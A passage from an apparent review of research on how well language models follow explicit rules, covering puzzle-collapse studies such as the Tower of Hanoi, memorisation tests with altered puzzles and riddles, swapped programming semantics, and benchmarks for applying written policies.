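- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.
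- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A simulator checked every move. The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek V3. On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and generated less text. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

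The reasoning models also began to write less as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of their output budget left. When the researchers put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to execute it, the model still failed at about the same number of disks. Checker Jumping gave the same result. Executing an algorithm should be much easier than finding one, so this appears to be a failure to follow explicit rules.

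### Were the tests fair?

The first published reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Some of its three main objections have held up better than others.

The clearest criticism concerns River Crossing. With six or more pairs, a three-person boat can't get everyone across safely, but the original test included such cases and counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They say their conclusion still holds because the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings to solve.

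Lawsen also argues that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much text a model can produce. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit fits the 4,095 moves of a twelve-disk solution but not the 8,191 moves of a thirteen-disk one. Yet most of the models failed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges in the revised comment. An earlier version put the maximum number of disks much lower because it assumed that models write out the whole move list at every step.

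The revised argument is that models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long, and Lawsen cites a transcript in which a model gives this reason for stopping. That may explain some of the incomplete answers, but not wrong moves near the beginning. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) leaves out any puzzle whose shortest solution wouldn't fit within a model's output limit. For a model that can write 32,000 tokens, it stops the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks, which need about 3,060 tokens for the moves. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.21% on the benchmark's ten hardest kinds of task, which include the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and graph colouring. That average doesn't show how it did on the Tower of Hanoi alone, but it shows that lack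 of space can't explain every failure on puzzles like these.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, then started a new request from the position it had reached, so no single answer was long. In ten trials at each size, the model still had serious difficulty at around eight disks.

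The same researchers found the opposite for River Crossing. Once they left out the impossible cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably brought 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. The solution takes 197 crossings but is repetitive, since one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. The model had far more difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of crossings work. The number of pairs, and even the number of moves, predicted difficulty poorly.

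### Small errors over many moves

Length still matters when every move carries some risk of error. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and the chance is the same and independent each time, it completes L moves without an error with probability p^L. This table applies the formula to the Tower of Hanoi:

| Disks | Moves | 99% correct per move | 99.9% correct per move | 99.99% correct per move |
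|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model solves the ten-disk puzzle about 36% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires cutting errors to one in 10,000 moves. Scores can therefore collapse suddenly as the number of disks grows, even if the error rate per move stays constant. At 99% accuracy per move, the expected score is 73% with five disks, 28% with seven and under 1% with nine.

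The same calculation can also apply to the rules in a system prompt. A shop's chatbot that follows its rule in 99.9% of replies has only about a 36% chance of following it in all of 1,023 replies. This assumes that lapses are independent, which real lapses hardly are, and a user trying to cause one will look for the messages most likely to succeed.

A constant error rate per move can't fully explain the Hanoi results, because the first mistake would then come after about the same number of moves whatever the size of the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before the fiftieth with twelve. It was also nearly perfect on the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but went wrong after about four moves of River Crossing. Some moves are evidently harder for a model than others, and larger puzzles may make each move harder.

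Language models normally choose each token with some randomness, which gives a long answer many chances to go wrong. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether this explained the collapse by turning the randomness off for DeepSeek R1. The model still collapsed, and slightly earlier. With randomness, it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. Unlucky token choices were therefore not the main cause, but errors may still accumulate, because a model that always picks its most probable next move can still pick a wrong one.

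The splitting experiment by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues has a similar limitation. Short requests remove the pressure on output length, but the model must still make all 255 moves correctly to solve the eight-disk puzzle. Their result is evidence that an output limit is not the full explanation, but accumulated error could still be.

The same issue arises in a broader study from April 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine tasks. They kept the three puzzles about disks, checkers and boats, and added Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, satisfiability, graph colouring, letter arithmetic and measuring water with two jugs. They could make each task harder without changing its rules, and a program accepted only fully valid solutions. The models did well on small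 cases but lost accuracy quickly as the difficulty rose, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and doing better on one family of puzzles didn't carry over to others.

Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle shortcuts. They expected step-by-step reasoning to degrade gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly. But the formula p^L, which they also use, predicts an abrupt fall even for a system that applies the right procedure with occasional slips. Their collapse threshold doesn't distinguish reasoning from pattern matching either, because they define it as the difficulty at which accuracy falls fastest, and every declining curve has such a point, even a gradual one.

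Errors in individual moves would be better evidence. If the error rate per move stays flat as the puzzle grows, the model is carrying out the procedure imperfectly. If it jumps at a certain size, the model has probably stopped following the procedure or never learned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's early failure with twelve disks suggests the second, but this is one model from early 2025, and the result may not hold for the models of late 2026.

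### Writing a program instead

Finally, Lawsen objects to asking models for a list of moves. He asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although the full list has 32,767 moves. Lawsen concedes that he ran too few trials for a proper statistical test.

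Shojaee and colleagues answer that tools would defeat the purpose of their test. Programs that solve these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without working anything out. They compare the test to a maths exam in which the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student can find them by hand.

Both sides are partly right, because they are measuring different abilities. The program shows that a model can state the procedure, while the move list shows whether it can carry the procedure out reliably without help. Asking for a program is the better way to get the puzzle solved, but a chatbot usually has no program to apply the instructions in its system prompt and must apply them itself in every reply. Carrying out a procedure without a program is therefore the more relevant skill for rule-following, although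 a thousand-move puzzle is an odd way to test it.

Writing programs helped models on HyperLogic-Hard, even though its puzzles have no standard solution to remember. Zhang and colleagues let the models write and run code in a sandbox (an isolated computer) for up to three hours. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 15.6% to 55.7%, and every other model gained at least 16 percentage points. Most of the programs were simple Python scripts that listed candidate solutions and discarded those that broke a rule, which was the bookkeeping the models had been worst at.

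The best model still failed to solve almost half of the problems. Zhang and colleagues then gave the models the logic library they had used to compute the official answers. Five models improved and two got worse, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which fell from 26.0% to 20.0%. A solver computes the consequences of whatever rules it receives, so if the model translates a rule wrongly, the solver will solve a different problem from the one posed.

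### Legal moves and good moves

A player can follow every rule of a game and still lose. In a small version of Checker Jumping, two red checkers start on the left and two blue ones on the right, with a gap in the middle (R R _ B B). The player can swap the colours in eight moves. But if the player starts with two legal moves, sliding one red checker into the gap and then the other up behind it, the position becomes _ R R B B. No checker can then move, because checkers can't move backwards or jump over two others.

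Models sometimes follow a puzzle's rules without solving it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi together, taking turns to propose the next few moves. The pair did worse than a single copy and began to struggle with only four disks. In most trials, they made many legal moves in a row but went back and forth between positions without reaching the goal.

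An overall success rate doesn't separate illegal moves from pointless ones, and a developer worried about jailbreaks mainly cares about the illegal ones. For that developer, Shojaee and colleagues' records of the first illegal move are more informative than their success rates.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, withholds the rules, so a model has to discover how each game-like environment works by acting in it. The best score was 0.50% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Such a large gain on unfamiliar tasks within months is another reason not to treat the 2025 Hanoi results as a permanent limit. ARC-AGI-3 is less useful than the Tower of Hanoi, where the rules are given, for studying how models follow known rules, because a bad move may come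 from correctly applying a wrong guess about the rules.

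## Do correct answers come from the stated rules or from familiar patterns?

A model can answer a logic problem correctly without applying the rules in it. The answer may have been in its training data, or the problem may have a feature that usually goes with that answer. To test for this, researchers alter problems so that the rules lead to one answer and the familiar pattern to another. Most models do much worse on the altered problems. But training that makes a model memorise puzzles can also make it better at new ones, and the strongest reasoning models do well with at least some altered rules when the problems are short.

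### A shortcut in the logic itself

RuleTaker's near-perfect scores suggested that a transformer could learn forward chaining from examples. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested this with BERT, a small transformer, on even simpler problems. Each problem lists some facts ("Alice is happy") and Horn rules involving 5 to 30 adjectives, and BERT must decide whether they imply that another adjective applies. The wording comes from fixed templates, and no problem needs more than six steps.

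BERT is large enough for the task. The researchers set its weights by hand so that the first layer reads the text and each later layer carries out one step of forward chaining, and this version solved every problem. If a trained BERT fails, the cause must therefore be what it learned.

The researchers generated problems in two ways. The rules-first method draws facts and rules at random and then works out what follows. The answers-first method decides which adjectives are true and then draws facts and rules that agree with that decision. Either method can produce any problem of this type, but some problems are common under one and rare under the other. These were the scores on six-step questions:

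| Trained on | Tested on rules-first problems | Tested on answers-first problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rules-first problems | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first problems | 69.2% | 99.0% |

After training on both kinds of problems together, BERT scored 95.6% on new problems from the same mixture. When the researchers slightly adjusted the answers-first method so that more conclusions had several possible proofs, the score dropped to 55.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Forward chaining gives the right answer on all of these sets, so BERT must have learned something else.

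The model partly learned to use the number of rules. In Horn logic, an extra rule can add conclusions but never remove one, so a statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules. Among the rules-first problems, the answer was "true" about half the time with 38 rules and 92.7% of the time with 80. A model could therefore do well on problems with many rules by counting the rules without reading them.

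Zhang and colleagues confirmed that BERT used this shortcut. They rebalanced the problems so that the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer, and the model trained on the original rules-first problems scored only 88.3% on the rebalanced ones at six steps. A model trained on the rebalanced problems scored 68.1% on the answers-first set, up from 57.3%, but most of the gap remained.

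Other shortcuts remained, including the number of facts and the average rule length, and they were stronger in combination. The answer was "true" for 90.8% of the rules-first problems with 15 facts, and for 99.1% of those that also had 58 rules of a certain average length. To balance that one combination, the researchers would have had to generate at least 55 problems for every one they could keep, so they concluded that it was impossible to remove every shortcut from the training data.

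BERT had to answer in a single pass, without writing out any steps, so we can't infer much from its failure about how a current reasoning model would do. The experiment is more useful as evidence that testing a model on new problems from the generator that produced its training data can't show whether the model has learned the rules, because the shortcuts work on those problems too.

### Test questions in the training data

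Large language models may also have seen the test questions during training, which is known as contamination. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a check that uses two kinds of edit. The first is a small edit that changes the meaning of a question. A model that works out the answer should then change it, while one that recalls the answer will tend to repeat the old one. The second is a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. A model that works out the answer should still be right, but one that relies on recall may fail because the new wording no longer matches what it memorised.

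Other checks, such as translating the questions or using only problems published after the model's training data ends, can miss a model that has merely been trained on similar puzzles. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of such training by training models on knights-and-knaves puzzles, so they knew exactly which puzzles each model was trained on.

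### Knights and knaves with one statement changed

Suppose Cora says "Dan is a knave" and Dan says "We are both knights". A person is a knight exactly when their statement is true. If B₁ stands for "Cora is a knight", B₂ for "Dan is a knight", and S₁ and S₂ for what they say, a solution must satisfy

(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂)

The symbol ⇔ means that both sides are true or both are false. There are four possibilities to check. The last column shows a different statement that Dan could have made.

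| Cora | Dan | Cora: "Dan is a knave" | Dan: "We are both knights" | Dan: "At least one of us is a knight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | True | True |
| Knight | Knave | True | False | True |
| Knave | Knight | False | False | True |
| Knave | Knave | True | False | False |

In the original puzzle, only the second row works, so Cora is the knight and Dan is the knave. With Dan's other statement, only the third row works, so the two swap roles. The new puzzle looks almost the same and is about as hard, but a model that recalls the old solution will get both people wrong.

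Xie and colleagues automated the writing and altering of knights-and-knaves puzzles. Their generator draws a random statement for each of two to eight people, using "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if". A solver tries every combination of knights and knaves and keeps only the puzzles with exactly one solution. A third program, the perturber, replaces one statement or part of one and makes sure the solution has changed. It can also change only the wording, for example by reordering the statements or using unusual names.

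The researchers then defined a memorisation score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles, and 60 of those 80 after the change. Its accuracy is 0.80 and its consistency is 0.75, so its score is 0.80 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.20. A low score is a good sign only when accuracy is high, since a model that solves nothing also scores zero.

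The score can also be high for reasons other than memorisation. A model that reasons properly but makes random mistakes on one puzzle in five would solve 80 of the 100 originals and about 64 of the altered versions of those 80. It would score 0.16 without having memorised anything. Researchers should therefore compare scores on the puzzles a model trained on with scores on new puzzles of the same size. Xie and colleagues did so and generally found higher scores on the training puzzles, as we would expect if the models had memorised them.

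### Memorising and learning at the same time

The researchers trained two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. They trained some versions on the answers alone and others on worked solutions as well. GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all its training puzzles. On the eight-person training puzzles, memorisation scores reached about 0.5, meaning the model solved about half of the puzzles in their original form but not after a small change. Changes to the logic hurt performance more than most changes to the wording, so the models had not just stored the text.

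One change of wording was an exception, as accuracy fell to nearly zero when the puzzle was changed so that knights always lie and knaves always tell the truth. The new definition was in the prompt, but the models apparently still answered as if knights told the truth.

Yet the same training improved the models' accuracy on puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size usually helped with other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked solutions, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. About 10²⁴ puzzles of that size are possible, so the model can't have memorized the answers to all of them.

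The memorisation score can rise even as a model becomes more consistent, because it multiplies the share of puzzles the model solves by the share of those it fails after a change. In a hypothetical example, a model early in training solves 30% of its training puzzles and fails 80% of those after a change, for a score of 0.24. Later it solves 90% and fails half of those after a change, so the score rises to 0.45 although the model copes with changes better than before. The measured scores for Llama 3 8B followed this pattern.

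Llama 3 8B improved even when every training answer was wrong about at least one person, perhaps because the answers were still right about some of the others. GPT-4o-mini improved only when at most about half the answers contained such errors. Xie and colleagues also fitted a probe, a simple classifier, on Llama 3 8B's internal activations. In the middle layers, it separated true statements about a puzzle from false ones almost perfectly. They scored the probe on the same statements they had fitted it to, which inflates its accuracy, but it did much worse on the model before training.

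So a model can memorise puzzles and still learn something more general. It is less clear how general, because the new puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, and BERT's shortcuts worked under those conditions. Success on other puzzle sizes makes a very crude shortcut unlikely, but Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned shortcuts that solve only some of the puzzles.

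### Famous puzzles without the trick

Other researchers test models on puzzles that were almost certainly in the training data. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) turns 25 well-known puzzles into 149 variants with different answers. In one classic, three ants on the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that two of them collide is 3/4. In the variant, all three go clockwise, so they can't collide. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families still answered 3/4.

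The study tested eleven models, which solved the original puzzles almost perfectly. On the variants, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best with 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o got 29.5%, and five small open models got between 22.1% and 49.7%. Giving the open models a longer prompt, with instructions such as not to use memorised solutions or make unstated assumptions, raised their scores by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

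Not every wrong answer came from recall. In the ant puzzle, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". One model's output explicitly interpreted this odd phrase as "randomly pick a direction", and a person might well have made the same correction. In another puzzle, a dog crosses a river without getting its fur wet, and the only accepted answer is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen river is also plausible, but count it as wrong.

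In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by accepting any logically valid answer. They paired 30 riddles with versions that have no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, and all nine did worse without the trick.

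The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is stronger evidence of recall than the drop in scores, because it links the mistakes to what each model had memorised.

The 100 adults in the study by Fascendini and colleagues did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the real ones (50.5%), the opposite of the models. But this comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. Someone who has never heard of a horse called Friday has no remembered answer to be misled by. People may rely on familiar patterns too, as Fascendini and colleagues note that children often overuse a strategy they have just learned. A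 test of people who know the original riddles well would show whether they make the same mistakes as the models.

Whether people share the weakness hardly matters to a developer, because a model that has it will still give wrong answers when a rule departs from the usual case.

### When a plus sign means minus

Computer programs allow a more exact version of this test. A programming language has precise rules for what each symbol does, and a researcher can change those rules while keeping the program the same. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models short programs in a small version of C, with a full set of rules, and asked for the final value of each variable.

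In some tests the rules swapped familiar symbols, so that + meant subtraction and < meant "greater than". With x = 7 and y = 2, x + y is then 5. In others, the rules replaced the familiar symbols with letters from a rare ancient script, which have no usual meaning in programming. Most of the eleven models could match the rules to plain descriptions almost perfectly, even after the changes, so they generally understood the notation. These are the scores of five of them on 162 programs written by people:

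| Model | No rules given | Usual symbols | New symbols | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, with chain of thought | 75% | 75% | 56% | 3% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 82% | 71% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 100% | 94% | 97% |

GPT-5-mini got every program right without any rules, so its 99% with the usual symbols doesn't show that it used the rules. The last two columns are more informative because the model needs the stated rules in both, but only the swapped symbols have a familiar meaning that it must ignore. Llama 3.3 70B solved over half of the programs with new symbols and almost none with swapped ones, which suggests that much of its difficulty with swapped symbols came from their familiar meanings.

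Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the swapped rules almost perfectly, so not all language models fail this way. Other models were less reliable than the table suggests. When Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the same rules in a second, more fine-grained notation, QwQ 32B scored 98% with the usual symbols but only 7% with the swapped ones. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on much more complicated programs generated by another program, typically about 800 lines long, scoring 69% with the usual symbols, 49% with the new ones and 26% with the swapped ones. Longer programs are harder anyway, but they also give a model more chances to revert to the usual meaning.

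Many rules in a system prompt resemble the swapped symbols, because they require a model to act differently than it normally would. A chatbot usually answers tax questions, but the shoe shop tells it not to. The two cases differ in training, since developers train chatbots to follow such instructions, while hardly any training text treats a plus sign as a minus.

### Unfamiliar problems or harder ones?

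Besides recalling an answer or reasoning it out, a model can recognise what kind of problem it has and apply the usual solution for that kind. People who know the quadratic formula do the same, and it works as long as the problem really is of that kind. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation narrowly, as reproducing previously seen text almost word for word. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) treat this as an extreme case of applying familiar solutions to recognised problems.

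Their study uses a family of puzzles about what people know. In the best-known one, two children can see each other's foreheads but not their own, and their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. A child who sees a clean forehead knows at once that her own is muddy. If both say they don't know, each can work out that both are muddy, because either would have known at once if the other had been clean.

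Gabay and colleagues generated puzzles of this type with ten participants, using three classic stories and four new ones, such as one about gymnasts waiting to hear who has reached a final. Most of the models in their main analysis solved the standard puzzles in both the classic and new stories, whereas earlier studies had found that small changes in wording greatly reduced models' performance. The researchers then let each participant see only a random selection of the others. The simple formula that solves the standard puzzles doesn't work in this version, and every model's accuracy fell sharply.

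The researchers acknowledge that the new version also takes more work, so that fall doesn't prove that the models had relied on a familiar pattern. Changing only the story gives better evidence, because the logic stays the same. In the version with random views, GPT-5 did better with the new stories than with the classic ones, which suggests that the famous puzzles led it to use a solution that no longer applied. The smaller GPT-5-nano, however, did better with the classic stories.

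Reasoning models seem less prone to answering from familiar patterns. On the *PHANTOM RECALL* variants, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed and missed only three that GPT-4o solved, although the two models differ in more than the length of their reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning, so its 50.7% average may understate what they can do. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop in that study and averaged 91% over both kinds of riddle. Repeating the test with extended reasoning would show whether the other models can close the gap.

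## Does skill with formal rules carry over to ordinary language?

Recent models solve a logic problem about equally well in plain English and in invented words if the sentences are simple. They do much worse with rules written for people, such as tax instructions and procurement standards, which have exceptions and apply to facts spread across several documents. Training on logic puzzles raises scores on tests of mathematics and other reasoning, but there is little evidence so far that it helps models apply written policies.

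### The same logic in other words

*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) presents the same logic problems in two vocabularies, one of ordinary English words ("Every monkey is asleep") and one with nonsense words from Lewis Carroll ("Every rath is mimsy"). In the second version, a model can rely only on the logic, because there are no real-world facts about raths.

The problems use first-order logic, which extends the logic of propositions with "all" and "some". The researchers scored three skills separately:

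- In symbolization, the model translates a sentence into a formula. "All raths are uffish" becomes ∀x (Fx → Gx), which reads "for every x, if x is a rath, then x is uffish".
- In validity assessment, the model reads a few premises and decides which of six statements must follow.
- In countermodel construction, the model shows that an argument fails by describing a small situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Suppose someone argues that all raths are uffish and Zindle is uffish, so Zindle is a rath. A countermodel needs only two creatures, both uffish, of which the first is a rath and the second is Zindle.

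The countermodel problems consist of formulas, so they have no English version. A solver accepted any formula equivalent to the correct one and any countermodel that worked. These are the scores of five of the ten models:

| Model | Validity, English | Validity, invented words | Symbolization, English | Symbolization, invented words | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 87% | 72% | 74% | 10% |
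| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 96% | 79% | 76% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 96% | 76% | 71% | 42% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 95% | 85% | 82% | 89% |
| o3 | 99% | 99% | 94% | 97% | 99% |

The ten models averaged 83.0% on validity in English and 84.4% in invented words, and 70.7% and 69.2% on symbolization. They evidently didn't need to know what the words meant. But both versions use the same sentence patterns, with three names and 13 predicates, so the comparison tests a change of vocabulary but not the looser phrasing that RuleTaker's models failed on.

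The last column shows that a logical skill can be narrow. GPT-4o usually picked the right conclusion but could rarely show why an invalid argument was invalid. Formatting mistakes explain only part of this, since 72.9% of the failed countermodels across all the models were correctly formatted but didn't show that the argument was invalid. The two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3 32B and o3, did well at all three skills. For the others, a high validity score was a poor predictor of performance even on closely related logic tasks.

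Another way to change the wording is to leave the question in English and put the rule in logical notation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond Instruction Following* with their RuleBench benchmark, which covers family relationships, criminal charges, harmful content, science and mathematics. For example, "If person A likes person B, then person B likes person A" becomes Likes(x, y) ⊢ Likes(y, x). The seven models tested, all from 2023 and 2024, usually did better with the English rule. On questions about family relationships with two irrelevant rules in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 62.7% with English rules and 43.1% with formal ones, while GPT-4 Turbo scored about 54% with either.

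Newer models don't consistently do better with either English rules or logical notation. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, wrote every rule in both forms and put 1,000 of them in the prompt. On questions that needed a chain of rules, GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% with English and 35.3% with notation, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.3% with English and 51.3% with notation. On questions that needed only one rule, both models did better with notation. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 98% with notation and 80% with English.

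### When the formal answer isn't the sensible one

Ordinary words, unlike invented ones, have meanings that can conflict with a rule. Sun and colleagues tested what happens when a rule contradicts what a model has learned. They replaced each rule's conclusion with a random wrong one and counted an answer as correct if it followed the altered rule.

In one task, the model sorts harmful text into categories. GPT-4o got 99.7% right when given a true rule, but followed a false rule only 8.2% of the time. That rose to 68.4% when the prompt also contained two rules that didn't apply. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the false rules every time. The results therefore depended a good deal on how the prompt presented the rule, as well as on the model's prior knowledge.

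GPT-4o was not obviously doing worse here. Some of the altered rules were absurd, such as one that made a man somebody's daughter-in-law, and a reader who found such a rule in a real document would suspect a misprint. The swapped programming symbols in the previous section were different because the prompt defined a complete and consistent new language. A model that rejects rules that look like mistakes will sometimes be right, but it will also reject unusual rules that the user meant.

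People sometimes reject a conclusion that follows from premises that each seem acceptable on their own. Suppose we are told that Anne is in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that she is not in Sweden. If P is "Anne is in Stockholm" and Q is "Anne is in Sweden", the premises are "P or Q" and "not Q", so P follows. Anne would then be in Stockholm but not in Sweden, which anyone who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden will reject. Most people silently add the rule "if P, then Q". With that rule the premises are contradictory, because P implies Q and the second premise denies Q. The sensible response is to say that something in the description must be wrong.

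*RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2025) is a dataset of arguments of this kind, together with similar ones whose conclusions people do accept. Most of the seven models tested, including GPT-4o, had mediocre accuracy and tended to apply the logical rule too rigidly. The dataset is designed so that a model that treats sentences purely as formulas will fail, although the same model would get a perfect score on most of the benchmarks described so far.

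The difference also matters for rules in a system prompt. If the shoe shop tells its chatbot to decline every question unrelated to its products, and a customer asks whether the shop opens on Sundays, the literal rule requires a refusal, though the owner would almost certainly want the chatbot to answer. A strict automatic check would count the helpful reply as a violation, so tests that rely on such checks need rules whose literal and intended meanings match.

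### Finding and applying written rules

A written policy usually contains many rules, and the reader must work out which of them apply to a case. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests this with real rules for airline baggage fees, transactions between NBA basketball teams and US income tax. In the tax problems, the model has to follow the instructions on the forms to calculate what a taxpayer owes or gets back. Several newer tests separate the difficulties that these problems combine.

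One difficulty is finding the right rule. RuleWorld, a benchmark by Yu, Cao and colleagues, puts 1,000 rules in the prompt. The rules are deliberately strange (entering a forest sets a person on fire, for example), so a model can't rely on general knowledge. The relevant rule also often shares few words with the question. Among the models given all the rules in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, 77.6%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 72.8%. Three older models scored between 74.2% and 89.8% when given only the rules they needed, clearly higher than when they had to pick them out of the full set. The researchers conclude that the main challenge is to find the right rules and apply them accurately. Their rules are short and never conflict, so they are probably easier to apply than those in a real policy.

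*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by partly the same team, added exceptions, conflicts and priorities. For example, a refund policy might allow returns within seven days but exclude opened items unless they are defective. The researchers extracted simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries, then used language models to make them more complicated. Each of the 96 scenarios requires five rules from a pool of 200. Another language model graded the answers against criteria worth 100 points in total, with no partial credit for any criterion.

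GPT-5.5 did best when all five rules came from the same kind of document, with 53.8 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best when they came from different kinds, with 50.3. Combining sources mainly made relevant rules harder to find, since the share of them that models cited fell by an average of 12 percentage points. Models had the most trouble with rules that contained an exception, correctly applying 34.6% of them, compared with 42.7% of rules that contained a conflict.

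Even among answers that cited all five relevant rules, 65.6% misapplied at least one. Average scores also fell from 68.1 on scenarios that needed two sequential steps to 31.2 on those that needed four.

These scores probably understate what the models can do, because the researchers switched off extended reasoning wherever the settings allowed it. Models also earned marks for following the reference chain of reasoning, so a model that reached the right decision by another valid route could lose points. In a check of GPT-5.5's answers, the automatic scores correlated well with human ones (0.81), but the human graders used the same criteria.

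### Right decisions with missing reasons

For many institutional decisions, the reasons matter as much as the outcome. Suppose an insurer rejects a claim because the customer missed a deadline that the insurer had waived. If the policy never covered the damage, the rejection is still correct, but the stated reason is wrong and would lead to a wrong decision for the next customer whose damage is covered.

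In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what share of models' correct answers had incomplete or inconsistent reasons. They gave six open-weight models questions about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions, and had a language model extract the reasons from each chain of thought. A program then checked whether the reasons covered every required condition, used the right rules and evidence, and combined them correctly. The share averaged 40.2%, ranging from 24.8% for Qwen3.5 27B to 76.7% for a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1.

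An incomplete reason can still be a good one, because Zhao and colleagues count an answer as incomplete if it omits a required condition, even when everything it states is true and enough to settle the case. The automatic labels were also stricter than human review. In a check of 360 answers, the program labelled as complete only 78.5% of those that reviewers considered complete, so the true share of incomplete answers is probably somewhat lower than 40.2%. Still, the result resembles the one from ProofWriter, where a model reached many right answers without a correct proof, even on tidy template sentences.

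Existing models are poor at spotting the missing reasons in another model's answers, though it would help if they could. The researchers asked 17 evaluators, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to score correct answers by how complete their grounds were. The best evaluator ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random scoring.

### Rules and facts spread over many files

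In most of these tests, the facts of the case fit into a paragraph or two. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) spreads them across separate files, as in an office. To assess someone's tax, a model might have to combine a taxpayer profile, salary records and a statement of royalties. It can open and search the files and run code, within a 30-minute limit. The 240 problems use real rule collections from six fields, and people checked each problem and its solution.

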